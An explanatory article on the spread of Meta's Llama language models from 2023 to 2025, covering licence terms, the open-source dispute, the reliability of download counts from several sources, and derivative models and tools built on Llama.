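# The spread of Meta's Llama models, 2023–2025: downloads, derivatives and use

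## What Meta released, and on what terms

Llama is a family of large language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Meta, the company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released the first Llama model in February 2023 and the last in April 2025. Meta let people copy the models to their own machines, while its best-known American rivals sold access to their strongest models over the internet. By April 2025, Meta reported 1.2 billion Llama downloads. It is hard to establish how much use those downloads led to, in large part because of how Meta released the models.

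### What a person can do with the weights

A trained model consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters, whose values are set during training. A "7B" model has about seven billion of them. A company that sells a model as an online service keeps the weights on its own servers. Customers send text and get text back, and the company can log what they send, alter the model or withdraw it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whatever the licence and whether or not the developer discloses the training data.

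Someone who has a model's weights needs no further cooperation from the developer. Meta pointed out in *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) that developers could customise the model fully, train it on new data and run it in their own data centre, in the cloud or on a laptop, without sharing any data with Meta. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data to change its behaviour or skills. Laptop users usually also rely on quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision. A 7B model takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 3.5 at 4 bits. People also merge models by combining their weights. A model made from another model's weights in any of these ways is a derivative, though some counts leave out quantised copies. People share many of these models on Hugging Face, the main public website for sharing weights.

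Because of the same independence, Meta cannot observe most use. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says the company cannot see what goes into or comes out of a downloaded model unless someone sends or publishes it. So the evidence on Llama's reach is indirect. Download counts record requests for a model's files, not people or use, and each source counts them differently. A published derivative is evidence that somebody worked with the weights, but not that anyone used the result. Token volume, the amount of text (in word fragments, or tokens) that a hosted model processes, measures use, but only at companies that host the model and release figures.

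### From approved researchers to anyone

Meta announced the first version, then spelled LLaMA, on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion parameters. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta argued that the smaller models would help researchers without large infrastructure, because a smaller model trained on more text is easier to retrain and takes far less computing power to experiment on. The licence prohibited commercial use. Meta granted access to the weights case by case to applicants from universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories.

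That arrangement lasted a week, until someone posted a link to a full copy of the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, on 3 March. In a statement quoted in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta did not deny the leak and defended its release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. It also started sending takedown requests. Vice says one early target was on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Other accounts say it was on Hugging Face, which would explain why Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, publicised the request.

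On 20 March 2023, Meta asked GitHub to remove a repository with a script for downloading the weights from another site (Meta, *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email*, 2023). GitHub applied the request to the original and every copy that users had made, 403 repositories in all. These were copies of the script, and nobody knows how many people had the weights themselves by then. Hugging Face's download counts do not include file-sharing traffic. In June, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complaining that Meta's vetting seemed to have been minimal and that the model was now available to anyone "without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

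Six weeks after the letter, Meta stopped vetting research credentials and opened Llama 2 to businesses. It kept both changes in later releases.

| Release | Date | Sizes (billions of parameters) | What changed for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 24 February 2023 | 7, 13, 33, 65 | Weights for approved researchers, no commercial use |
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | 7, 13, 70 | Commercial use; ready-made chat versions |
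| Llama 3 | 18 April 2024 | 8, 70 | About seven times as much training text; room for 8,000 tokens of input and output, up from 4,000 |
| Llama 3.1 | 23 July 2024 | 8, 70, 405 | Room for 128,000 tokens; eight languages; permission to train other models on outputs |
| Llama 3.2 | 25 September 2024 | 1, 3, 11, 90 | Models small enough for phones; first models that accept images |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2024 | 70 | A stronger replacement for the 70B model of Llama 3.1 |
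| Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | 109 (Scout), 400 (Maverick) | Image input in both models; twelve languages; room for up to 10 million tokens in Scout |

Meta trained the 405B model, the most ambitious of these, on more than 15 trillion tokens with over 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and described it as competitive with the leading closed models of the day, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company also conceded that an average developer would struggle to run it. Even after Meta had quantised it from 16 bits to 8, it needed a whole server. Most people who wanted it would therefore have used a hosting company, and more than 25 partners offered services for Llama 3.1 on the first day. Download counts can understate use, because a host can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers.

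Llama 4 was harder to run on a hobbyist's laptop for a different reason. Both models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of the weights (17 billion in each case) process any one token. This reduces computation, but the machine still has to hold all the weights in memory. Scout, the smaller model, needs about 55 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight. Llama 4 included no replacement for the 8B models that many people could run at home.

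### The community licence

From Llama 2 on, Meta released the weights under its own "community licence", with a new edition for each version. The *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) allows anyone who accepts its terms to use, copy, modify and redistribute the model worldwide without royalties, and to own the modifications they make. Using the model counts as acceptance. Meta may end the licence if the user breaches any term, and the user must then delete the files. The licence also ends for anyone who sues claiming that Llama infringes their intellectual property.

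Under the best-known condition, a company needs a separate licence, which Meta may refuse at its discretion, if the company and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before a version's release. Meta put this clause in the Llama 2 licence and kept it through Llama 4. The threshold applies only at release, so a company that outgrows it later keeps its rights to the version it has but needs permission for the next. Fortune (2023) read the clause as a move to lock out rivals, at odds with the altruistic tone of the launch. That reading seems right to me, because the clause affects competitors of Meta's size and almost nobody else.

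The licence includes an acceptable use policy. Much of Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* covers things that are illegal anyway, such as fraud and child exploitation. It goes further by banning military and espionage uses, the operation of critical infrastructure, attempts to remove the model's safety measures, and passing off its output as human work. Meta gives the example of an electric company, which may not use Llama to help manage a city's grid but may use it for unrelated work. Researchers and government agencies can ask for exceptions.

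Developers who pass Llama on, or build it into a product, must credit it. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), which is typical, requires them to supply a copy of the licence, keep a copyright notice with the files and display "Built with Llama" prominently on a website or in the documentation. If they use Llama to create or improve another model and then distribute that model, its name must begin with "Llama".

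The naming requirement also covers models that contain no Llama weights. If a developer trains an unrelated model on a large set of text generated by the 405B model, Meta requires the new model's name to begin with "Llama" but does not require the "Built with Llama" notice. A search for names that begin with "Llama" can therefore return models that are not derivatives in the ordinary sense, and it misses every derivative whose maker ignored the rule.

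The licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 barred anyone from using the models or their outputs to improve any large language model outside the Llama family. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (Mitchell, 2024) compares the two licences line by line and finds that Meta removed this ban in the Llama 3.1 licence of July 2024. The change may have made less difference in practice. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed it but said that researchers had mostly been ignoring the restriction.

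Starting with Llama 3.2, Meta has not licensed its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to individuals domiciled in the European Union or companies with their principal place of business there. People in the EU may still use a finished product that contains such a model. According to Meta, an American company may build such a product with developers in an EU office and sell it across Europe. Europeans could still develop with the text-only Llama 3.2 models, but both Llama 4 models are multimodal, so the exclusion covers that whole release.

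All these terms depend on people obeying them or someone noticing when they don't. Meta cannot inspect a downloaded model, and its policy gives an email address for reporting violations.

### The quarrel over "open source"

Meta calls Llama open source. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit organisation that maintains the standard definition of the term for software, has objected since Llama 2. Its definition requires that a licence not discriminate against persons, groups or fields of endeavour. In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the organisation argued that the 700-million-user clause discriminates against some users and that the acceptable use policy rules out some fields. It accepted that Meta might want such limits, but said that a licence containing them is not open source. It opposes restrictions on use because, it argues, nobody can foresee every use. Its example is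 the Linux kernel, which ended up in medical devices and rockets because its licence let anyone put it there.

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative (OSI) published a separate definition for AI, whose requirements include details about the training data. Meta disagreed. Axios reported in *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024) that a company spokesperson said there is "no single open source AI definition" and that older definitions do not fit the complexity of current models.

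That is a fair point about training data, where people who care about openness disagree on how much a developer should disclose, but it does not answer the original objection. A cap on the size of the user's business restricts users in the same way whether the product is a language model or a spreadsheet. The Open Source Initiative made this argument in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, a later statement on the Llama 3 licences, which says the new AI definition is irrelevant because the licences fail the old software test. The statement overstates the restriction in Europe by describing the licence as excluding everyone in the EU from the model. The exclusion in the policy covers only multimodal models and exempts end users. Meta is more careful in its FAQ than in its announcements. Its FAQ answers the question of whether Llama is open source by citing a "bespoke commercial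 license".

### Why Meta gave the weights away

Meta gave broader reasons for releasing its models as it broadened the licence. In February 2023 it said it wanted researchers outside the big laboratories to be able to study language models and work on their bias, toxicity and false statements. When Llama 2 launched, Zuckerberg argued that open source drives innovation because it lets many more developers build with the technology. A year later, with Llama 3.1, Meta also made a political case, arguing that openness would give more people the benefits of AI, keep power from concentrating in a few hands, and help the technology spread more evenly and safely.

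Meta was open about its self-interest. Zuckerberg's letter for the Llama 3.1 launch argued that open source was good for Meta too, and the company said it wanted open-access AI to become the industry standard. It proposed common interfaces, called Llama Stack, for the tools others would build around its models. If outside developers adopt Meta's designs, Meta can use their work more easily. The 700-million-user clause fits this motive well, since it lets nearly everyone use the model except the firms best placed to use it to compete with Meta.

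### After Llama 4

Llama 4 had a poor reception. Meta advertised a score above GPT-4o's on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and had not released. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer and that it would change its own rules. Some critics also accused Meta of training on test questions, which the company denied. Meta never released Behemoth, a third and much larger model with about two trillion parameters. Zuckerberg was reportedly unhappy with the results. In June 2025 he put the company's AI work under a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Alexandr Wang of the data-labelling company Scale AI.

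The division's first model, Muse Spark, was not a Llama, and Meta kept its weights private. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*, dated 8 April 2026, describes a multimodal model that reasons step by step and uses outside tools. The model replaced Llama in Meta's own chatbots.

Meta's short closed period ended on 10 August 2026, when it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters for personal computers, under the Apache License. This standard open-source licence has no user threshold, list of forbidden uses or rule about naming derivatives, so Glimmer's terms are looser than those of any Llama model.

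Meta had also promised to release the weights of its larger Muse Spark 1.2, and did so on 15 October 2026 under the name Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that the two are the same model. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time, and can run on two linked Mac Studio desktop computers. Meta returned to a licence of its own for this model, with "limited commercial terms" that let many developers, though evidently not all, use it for free.

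## How many times Llama was downloaded

Between September 2023 and April 2025, Meta announced rising download totals for Llama and changed its description of what it was counting. The last column gives the average daily downloads implied by the increase from the total in the row above.

| Date | Meta's total | What Meta said it was counting | Implied downloads a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 September 2023 | Over 30 million | "Llama-based models", through Hugging Face | 0.14 million (since launch) |
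| 29 August 2024 | Nearly 350 million | Llama models, on Hugging Face | 0.95 million |
| 19 December 2024 | Over 650 million | "Llama and its derivatives", no site named | 2.7 million |
| 18 March 2025 | Over 1 billion | Llama, no site named | 3.9 million |
| 29 April 2025 | 1.2 billion | Llama models, no site named | 4.8 million |

The first total, in Meta's *The Llama Ecosystem* (2023), is worded loosely enough to include other people's fine-tuned versions. Eleven months later, Meta's *With 10x growth since 2023, Llama is the leading engine of AI* (2024) gave a figure for Hugging Face alone and noted that people were also downloading the models from partners' services. The wording changed most clearly in Meta's *The future of AI* (2024), which added derivatives and dropped the reference to Hugging Face. Meta's *Celebrating 1 Billion Downloads of Llama* doesn't say which sites were counted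 or how. The 1.2 billion figure comes from Meta's LlamaCon conference, as reported in Mezha's *Meta reports that its Llama AI models have been downloaded 1.2 billion* (2025), which cites TechCrunch. Meta's own summary of the day, *Everything we announced at our first-ever LlamaCon* (2025), says only that downloads "surpassed one billion".

In August 2024 Meta also reported more than 20 million Hugging Face downloads in the previous month, or about 0.65 million a day. The daily average that autumn was four times as high. Most of the jump had happened by 19 November, when *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) put the total at over 600 million "on sites like" Hugging Face. Some of it may be real growth, since Meta released the phone-sized Llama 3.2 models in late September. But the jump coincided with the wider definition, and Meta never restated its older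 totals using that definition.

The daily rates are rough. Slashdot's *Meta's Llama AI Models Hit 1 Billion Downloads, Zuckerberg Says* dates the 650 million figure to early December, which would raise the autumn rate to about 3 million a day and lower the winter rate to about 3.4 million. The spring rate is calculated from two rounded numbers six weeks apart.

Meta's download figures from August and December 2024 are hard to reconcile. In December Meta said the total had doubled in three months, which implies about 325 million downloads by mid-September. That is less than the company had reported for Hugging Face alone in August. The discrepancy could come from loose rounding, or from comparing a new total that included derivatives with an old one that did not.

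Meta's earlier figures are also hard to reconcile. It reported more than 300 million downloads of "all Llama versions" on 23 July 2024, the day it launched Llama 3.1. To reach that total, downloads would have had to average about 27 million a month from September 2023. Yet Meta reported 10 million for the month before that period and just over 20 million for the month after it, when the release of Llama 3.1 should have increased downloads. Either there was a large peak in between, perhaps after Llama 3 came out in April, or the totals and the monthly figures cover different things.

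### What Hugging Face counts

A model on Hugging Face usually consists of many files, so the site counts requests for only a few of them. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the default is config.json, a small file that describes the model's structure. Every request for it counts as a download, whether for the file itself (GET) or only for details such as its size (HEAD). A program that already has the weights and is checking for a newer version can therefore add a download.

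The counting rule differs for GGUF, a file format popular for running quantised models on personal computers. Each GGUF file downloaded counts separately, so someone who downloads a collection of ten quantised versions adds ten to the total.

Hugging Face includes repeat downloads by the same user in these figures. It sells publishers an add-on with anonymised logs of individual requests, from which Meta could work out the number of unique downloaders. Meta has not given this number in any of its announcements.

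Even the all-time download totals can fall. In June 2026 a user who had been recording them daily reported that the total for one DeepSeek model had fallen by 10.4% in five days (*downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, 2026). Hugging Face staff replied that this was a known issue.

Download counts can far exceed the number of complete copies of a model that were downloaded. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) lists 20.6 million downloads of the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Llama model. At 16 bits per weight, one copy is about 810 gigabytes, so that many complete copies would total nearly 17 million terabytes. The instruction-tuned version, which most users would want, has only 3.9 million downloads. Most of the 20.6 million requests must have been for something much smaller than the full model.

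### The ATOM Report and Qwen's lead

Nathan Lambert and Florian Brand of Interconnects AI, which tracks open models, follow about 1,500 of the main language models released since ChatGPT. They exclude image generators and models that only classify text. They assign each model to the organisation that released it, so a fine-tuned Llama from another developer does not count towards Meta's total.

The download series starts in November 2023. Hugging Face supplied historical data up to 10 July 2025 for six developers, including Meta. Since then, the researchers have used their own program to read the public counters every day.

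Lambert and Brand find that Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, passed Llama in September 2025, with 325.4 million downloads to Llama's 323.7 million. They label each month by its first day, so these totals run to 31 August. By March 2026 Qwen had 942.1 million and Llama 476.0 million. The September gap was only half a per cent, so the exact date of the crossing is uncertain, but measurement error could not explain Qwen's later lead.

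Hugging Face's own figures for 2026 show a wider gap between Qwen and Meta's models. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* reports that the site counted 2,045 million Qwen downloads in the year up to mid-August. Fortune (2026) gives 227 million for all of Meta's models, or about a million a day. Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion Qwen downloads over six months, about 50% more than Hugging Face counted. Like Meta, it has announced a total well above an outside count.

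The ATOM data has a break in mid-2025. For earlier data, Lambert and Brand removed outliers using the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of a model's daily counts. In the usual form of this test, a day is an outlier if its count lies more than a set multiple of that range (2.5 here) beyond the middle half. From August 2025, they added unfiltered monthly increases to the filtered total. If a faulty script requested a model a million times in one day in 2024, the filter would probably remove those requests, but in 2026 they would all count.

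Growth after the break is therefore overstated relative to growth before it. Lambert and Brand's main finding is that all tracked downloads rose sixfold, from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion a year later, but the first figure is filtered and the second is largely unfiltered. Llama gained 152.3 million downloads in the six months to March 2026, almost a third of its total for the whole period. That is about 25 million a month, although Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* describes the family as having met its end in 2025.

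The break cannot explain all of Llama's late growth. All American models together had only 177 million downloads by March 2025, so Llama must have gained at least 147 million over the next six months, mostly in filtered data, which is nearly the same pace as afterwards. The unfiltered months may raise Qwen's count more than Llama's, because Qwen has more very small models and, according to Lambert and Brand, automated requests inflate the counts of small models in particular.

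### Counting each user once a day

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), by Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, uses the company's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. It counts at most one download per user per day, so a script that requests a model 500 times in a day counts once. It also excludes models with fewer than 200 downloads. This leaves 851,000 models of all kinds, including image and speech models, with 2.2 billion downloads in total.

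Elsewhere in the paper, Longpre and colleagues give a total of 1.7 billion "unique, cumulative downloads" for the whole site, which cannot be the same measure as the 2.2 billion for the 851,000 models. Those models account for 97.6% of downloads, so a total for the whole site should be slightly above 2.2 billion. The lower figure may come from an earlier extraction of the data or a stricter test of uniqueness, but they do not explain it. The 2.2 billion is the better figure to use because they attach it to their dataset.

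Counting each user once a day still includes programs that download the same old model every day. For example, vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, automatically downloads OPT-125M, an earlier Meta model, as part of its software tests. Longpre and colleagues therefore base many of their results on downloads made within a year of a model's creation, reasoning that people have usually moved on to something better by then.

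They publish no separate share for Llama. Their all-time ranking of developers gives 4.6% to "Facebook", the account for Meta's other research models, but Llama has its own account. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, no Meta account reached the top ten, and the tenth-place developer had 2.2%. That period includes Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4 but not Llama 3.1, which was released a few weeks earlier.

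Meta makes users accept its terms before they can download Llama from Hugging Face, and models with this kind of restriction made up about 3.6% of downloads in 2025. If that share was the same in all five years and Llama accounted for all of it, the official Llama models had about 80 million of the 2.2 billion downloads. This is a rough upper limit, and it excludes copies that other people uploaded without the restriction.

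One of those copies, a version of Llama 3.2 1B quantised to about 4 bits, ranked sixth among all models created that year, with 1.0% of downloads, while no official Llama model made the top ten.

Removing repeat downloads also changes the comparison between developers. In the public data, which includes repeats, Chinese models had 2.7 billion downloads, or 44.2% of the total for popular new models, according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*. After Longpre and colleagues removed the repeats, China's share for models of the latest year was 17.1%, with Qwen at 4.6% and DeepSeek at 9.6%. The two sets of figures may not cover exactly the same models, but the difference is large enough to suggest that Qwen's lead over Llama in download requests is a poor measure of how many more people were downloading it.

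### Why Meta's total is so much higher

The gap between Meta's figures and the ATOM data is widest in early 2025. In the ATOM data, all American models together had 177 million downloads by the start of March. On 18 March, Meta announced a billion downloads for Llama alone, more than five times as many.

Meta's download count differs from Lambert and Brand's ATOM series in several documented ways. Meta counted from February 2023, nine months before the ATOM series begins. By December 2024, Meta was including derivatives, which Lambert and Brand leave out of Llama's total, and was no longer counting only downloads from Hugging Face, as they do. Lambert and Brand also filter outliers in the data for this period. Both counts include automated requests, though the filter removes some of the largest bursts.

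How much each difference contributes to the gap has to be inferred. The start date explains little of it, since Meta's own figures suggest about 40 million downloads by November 2023. Subtracting those from Meta's August 2024 total for Hugging Face leaves about 310 million, still far above the 177 million that Lambert and Brand find for all American developers combined six months later. Both figures are for Hugging Face, so downloads from other sites cannot explain this part of the gap. The remaining explanations are the filter and, if Meta was already counting them, derivatives.

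Lambert and Brand mention "over 3 billion" downloads for the models they track, just before they describe the filter, but their regional totals add up to 2.04 billion. Filtering probably accounts for much of the difference.

Filtering cannot account for all of Meta's 1.2 billion, however. On 23 May 2026, over a year after LlamaCon, the 16 Llama models on Lambert and Brand's lists of the ten most downloaded in each size class had about 537 million downloads in total. A main Llama model missing from those lists could have had at most 39.4 million, the highest tenth-place total in any class. Reaching 1.2 billion would take another 17 models at that level. Meta was therefore probably counting many downloads of derivatives, many downloads from other sites, or both.

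Nobody outside Meta can say how many downloads were of Meta's own models and how many were of derivatives. According to Mezha, Meta's Chris Cox said at LlamaCon that tens of thousands of derivatives were being downloaded "hundreds of thousands of times each month". Taken literally, that is very small compared with the total, which was growing by roughly 140 million downloads a month. He may have been speaking loosely, given how popular the quantised copy of Llama 3.2 was.

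Even the unfiltered counts disagree. *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads* (Praas, Balland and Ríos, 2025) reports more than 500 million downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2025 alone, based on public Hugging Face data. The eight models from those two releases on Lambert and Brand's lists had only 379 million all-time downloads. Praas and colleagues may have included copies from other publishers, or Hugging Face may have revised its counters. If the 500 million figure is right, Meta's total is more plausible as a count of requests.

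### What one download can stand for

A bank that copies Llama to its own servers and offers it to 50,000 employees may appear in the data as one download, and so may a hosting company. Similarly, Praas and colleagues point out that users of LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer, need to download a model only once to keep using it.

At the other extreme, an automated test may download a model, check that the software loads it, delete it and repeat the process an hour later. Each run adds a download, though nobody reads the model's output. Such tests usually use small models. Partly for this reason, Lambert and Brand estimate, a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads they track.

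They nevertheless argue that downloads correlate strongly with the other evidence of use. That may be true across the market, but it fits Llama less well. Llama's share of token volume among the leading open models on the hosting service OpenRouter fell to zero by August 2025, while its downloads continued at about 25 million a month.

Download counts are more informative when they come from the same site and cover models of similar size. On that basis, Llama 3.1 held up well but Llama 4 did badly. In May 2026, the instruction-tuned 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 were still the most downloaded models in their size classes, with 152.4 million and 21.6 million downloads, although Qwen led overall. Thirteen months after release, neither Llama 4 Scout nor Llama 4 Maverick was among the ten most downloaded models in its class, although fewer than 4 million downloads would have been enough for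 either.

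## Models and tools built on Llama

The most thorough way to make a derivative of Llama is full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. This takes much more memory than running the model, so many people instead freeze the original weights and train an adapter, which is a small correction to some of them. In LoRA, the most popular method, the correction to a matrix of weights W is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the model uses W + BA in place of W. A typical matrix in the 7B Llama has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the correction takes about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. Anyone who uses the adapter also needs the original Llama weights.

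Merging needs no training. In the simplest case, someone averages the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same parent. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, found merging about 35 times as common among language models as among vision models. The descendants of merged language models also tended to have more downloads than those of their unmerged siblings.

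### How Hugging Face records a parent

On Hugging Face, uploaders can name a model's parent in the base_model field of its model card, the page that describes the model. According to the site's *Model Cards*, Hugging Face infers whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantised copy or a merge, though the uploader can set this by hand. The parent's page links to its declared descendants. Most counts of derivatives rely on the base_model field.

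Many people who upload models to Hugging Face leave the base_model field, which names the parent model, blank. Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of models on the site name a parent. Some of the rest have no parent to name, but nobody knows how many. Hugging Face records from March 2025 list no parent for two of the models that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had made from Qwen, even though "Qwen" is in their names. Even prolific uploaders sometimes had to be told about the field. In *Also specify base_model here to display in the hub UI*, on the page of one quantised Llama 3, Hugging Face's julien-c asked the uploader to fill it in, and the uploader promised to do so from then on.

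A count based on the field can also be too high. The March 2025 records list CogView4, an image generator with 6 billion parameters, as a fine-tune of a 9-billion-parameter language model, but CogView4 uses that model as a component for reading prompts. They also list Meta's own Llama 3.3 70B as a fine-tune of Llama 3.1 70B, so the count includes some official releases unless someone removes them.

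### Counting the derivatives

Meta counted more than 7,000 Llama derivatives on Hugging Face in September 2023. Its count rose to more than 60,000 in August 2024 and more than 85,000 that December, over five times as many as at the start of the year. These figures imply that people published roughly 3,000 derivatives a month in late 2023, 5,000 a month from January to August 2024 and nearly 7,000 a month in the autumn. Meta did not say whether it included quantised copies or how it identified derivatives whose makers had not named the parent model.

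Lambert and Brand measured Llama's share of the new derivatives that appeared each month. It rose from 25% in November 2023 to a peak of 44% in August 2024. By February 2026 it had fallen to 11%, while Qwen's share had risen from 1% in January 2024 to 69%. Llama could still gain more derivatives every month while losing share to a faster-growing rival. Llama never had a majority in this series, and in December 2023 the French company Mistral led with 57%. The series starts too late to cover the months after Llama 2 came out, when Llama had less competition.

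Lambert and Brand count a derivative only if its declared parent is on their list of tracked models and it has had more than five downloads. They leave out copies in GGUF and a similar format, MLX. Their count may therefore measure development work more closely than Meta's does, but it misses many second-generation models. They don't count a fine-tune of a little-known Llama fine-tune, for example. DeepSeek's version of Llama is on their list, but they presumably credit fine-tunes of it to DeepSeek.

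They date Qwen's lead in derivatives to June 2024, but that date looks wrong, because they attribute that month's unusual figures mostly to spam that got past the five-download filter and say that Meta led in the second half of 2024. The lasting change came after Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 in September 2024, and from May 2025 Qwen had at least 40% of new derivatives. Llama then had about 10%, a share that only Google's Gemma matched among Qwen's other rivals. Meta had released hardly any new models, so a fair number of developers were still choosing Llama versions that were at least a year old.

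### Four uses of the weights

Stanford researchers released Alpaca on 13 March 2023, 17 days after Meta announced LLaMA. The original LLaMA could continue a piece of text but was poor at following instructions. To make Alpaca, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 7B model on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers that they generated with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. According to *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024), the examples cost under $500, and three hours of training on eight Nvidia A100 chips cost under $100.

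A forum post about *Alpaca* quotes the team's blind comparison, in which the model beat text-davinci-003 in 90 cases and lost in 89. With so few comparisons, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, and the test covered only single requests, not longer conversations. The result was still remarkable for $600. The team later closed its public demo, partly because of hosting costs.

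Vicuna followed on 30 March. LMSYS, the research group that later started LMArena, fine-tuned the 13B LLaMA on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. Training cost about $300. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) reports that, in a "fun and non-scientific evaluation", GPT-4 rated the model at more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. A judge like GPT-4 can reward answers for sounding like ChatGPT, and Vicuna's training data would have taught it to sound that way.

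The low prices were possible because Meta had paid to train LLaMA and OpenAI had paid to train the models that wrote the example answers. Alpaca and Vicuna still showed that a small team could turn a raw language model into a usable chatbot within weeks, provided it could get the weights. Other researchers soon built on the results. LLaVA, for instance, extended Vicuna to process images.

Nvidia used Llama to make a smaller model that would run faster on its chips. For Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra-253B, released in April 2025, its engineers started from the 405B Llama and searched for parts they could shrink or remove with little loss of quality. They then trained the reduced model on about 150 billion tokens to recover lost quality. Next they fine-tuned it on worked solutions, many of them from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, and finished with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts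 problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. According to Nvidia's paper, this last stage took about 140,000 hours of H100 time. The finished model fits on one server with eight H100s and scored 76.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 71.5% for R1. Few outside groups could have afforded this work, but starting from Llama still saved Nvidia the cost of training a model of that size from scratch.

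DeepSeek used Llama to bring the abilities of its R1 model to smaller models. R1 reasons at length before it answers, but at 671 billion parameters it is too large for most people to run. In January 2025 the company released six smaller models trained to imitate R1 through a technique called distillation. Two were based on Llama, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and four on Qwen. DeepSeek fine-tuned them on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions, without using reinforcement learning. In its paper, DeepSeek put the computing cost of creating R1's fine-tuning data at about $10,000, on top of the much larger cost of R1 itself.

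The 70B Llama then solved 70.0% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American school pupils, compared with 63.6% for OpenAI's o1-mini and 9.3% for GPT-4o. By May 2026, according to Lambert and Brand, this Llama had 4.6 million downloads, the ninth most in its size class. The 32B Qwen that DeepSeek made in the same way had 24.7 million. The smaller model is cheaper to run, so the gap alone does not show that people preferred Qwen. However, DeepSeek had chosen Qwen for four of its six models when Llama still led in total downloads.

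### The repackagers

Most derivatives are less ambitious than these. Some uploaders specialise in quantising other people's models and converting them to the formats that particular programs need. Longpre and colleagues found that three of these organisations accounted for more than 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. The largest, lmstudio-community, supplies models for LM Studio and had 16.4%. The second, mlx-community, converts models for Apple computers. The third, comfy, mainly serves people who generate images and video, so little of its share can have come from Llama. Among the popular models that Longpre and colleagues examined in detail, quantised ones rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025.

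When Alibaba created a page for its QwQ-32B model on 5 March 2025, two repackagers created pages for their own copies two hours later. Six days after that, Hugging Face had recorded about 269,000 downloads for copies from three repackagers and 169,000 for Alibaba's original. The site counts each GGUF file separately, which inflates the figure for the copies. Still, a developer's own page can account for a minority of its model's recorded downloads, and people repackaged Llama in the same way.

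The people who repackage models also decide, in practice, which ones an ordinary laptop owner can try. Meta made Llama 3.2 small enough for a phone, but a phone app needs the model file in the right format, and often someone other than Meta made that file.

### Did Llama shape the wider field?

The Llama derivatives described so far all contain weights that Meta trained or weights computed from them. Llama's influence on models and tools without those weights is harder to establish, because their developers may have copied Meta or made the same choices for their own reasons.

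The strongest evidence of Llama's influence is the software built around it. In March 2023 the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. Within days, people were running the model on much weaker machines. Willison, in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, recorded that one user ran the 4-bit 7B model on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, at ten seconds per token. Another ran it on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token. A day later somebody reached one second per token on an older phone.

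Ollama, which appeared later in 2023, used llama.cpp to let people download and run a model with a single command. Both programs soon supported models from many other developers. Repackagers distributed Alibaba's QwQ in GGUF, a format from the llama.cpp project, so software that began with Llama helped Alibaba reach the same users.

Gerganov had already written a similar program for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, in 2022. The techniques therefore did not depend on Llama, and he or someone else would probably have applied them to the next good language model with available weights. But many people wanted to run Llama, and it was small enough to make the effort worthwhile. That probably brought the tools forward by some months, though it is hard to argue for a much larger effect.

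Many developers also adopted Llama's architecture, the arrangement of layers and calculations into which the weights fit. A model with this architecture works straight away in software that already supports Llama. The Hugging Face records label both Reka Flash 3, from the American company Reka, and ALLaM, a Saudi model for Arabic and English, with "LlamaForCausalLM", the name of the code that runs Llama. Neither has a declared parent, and their makers say they trained both from scratch, reusing Llama's design but not its weights.

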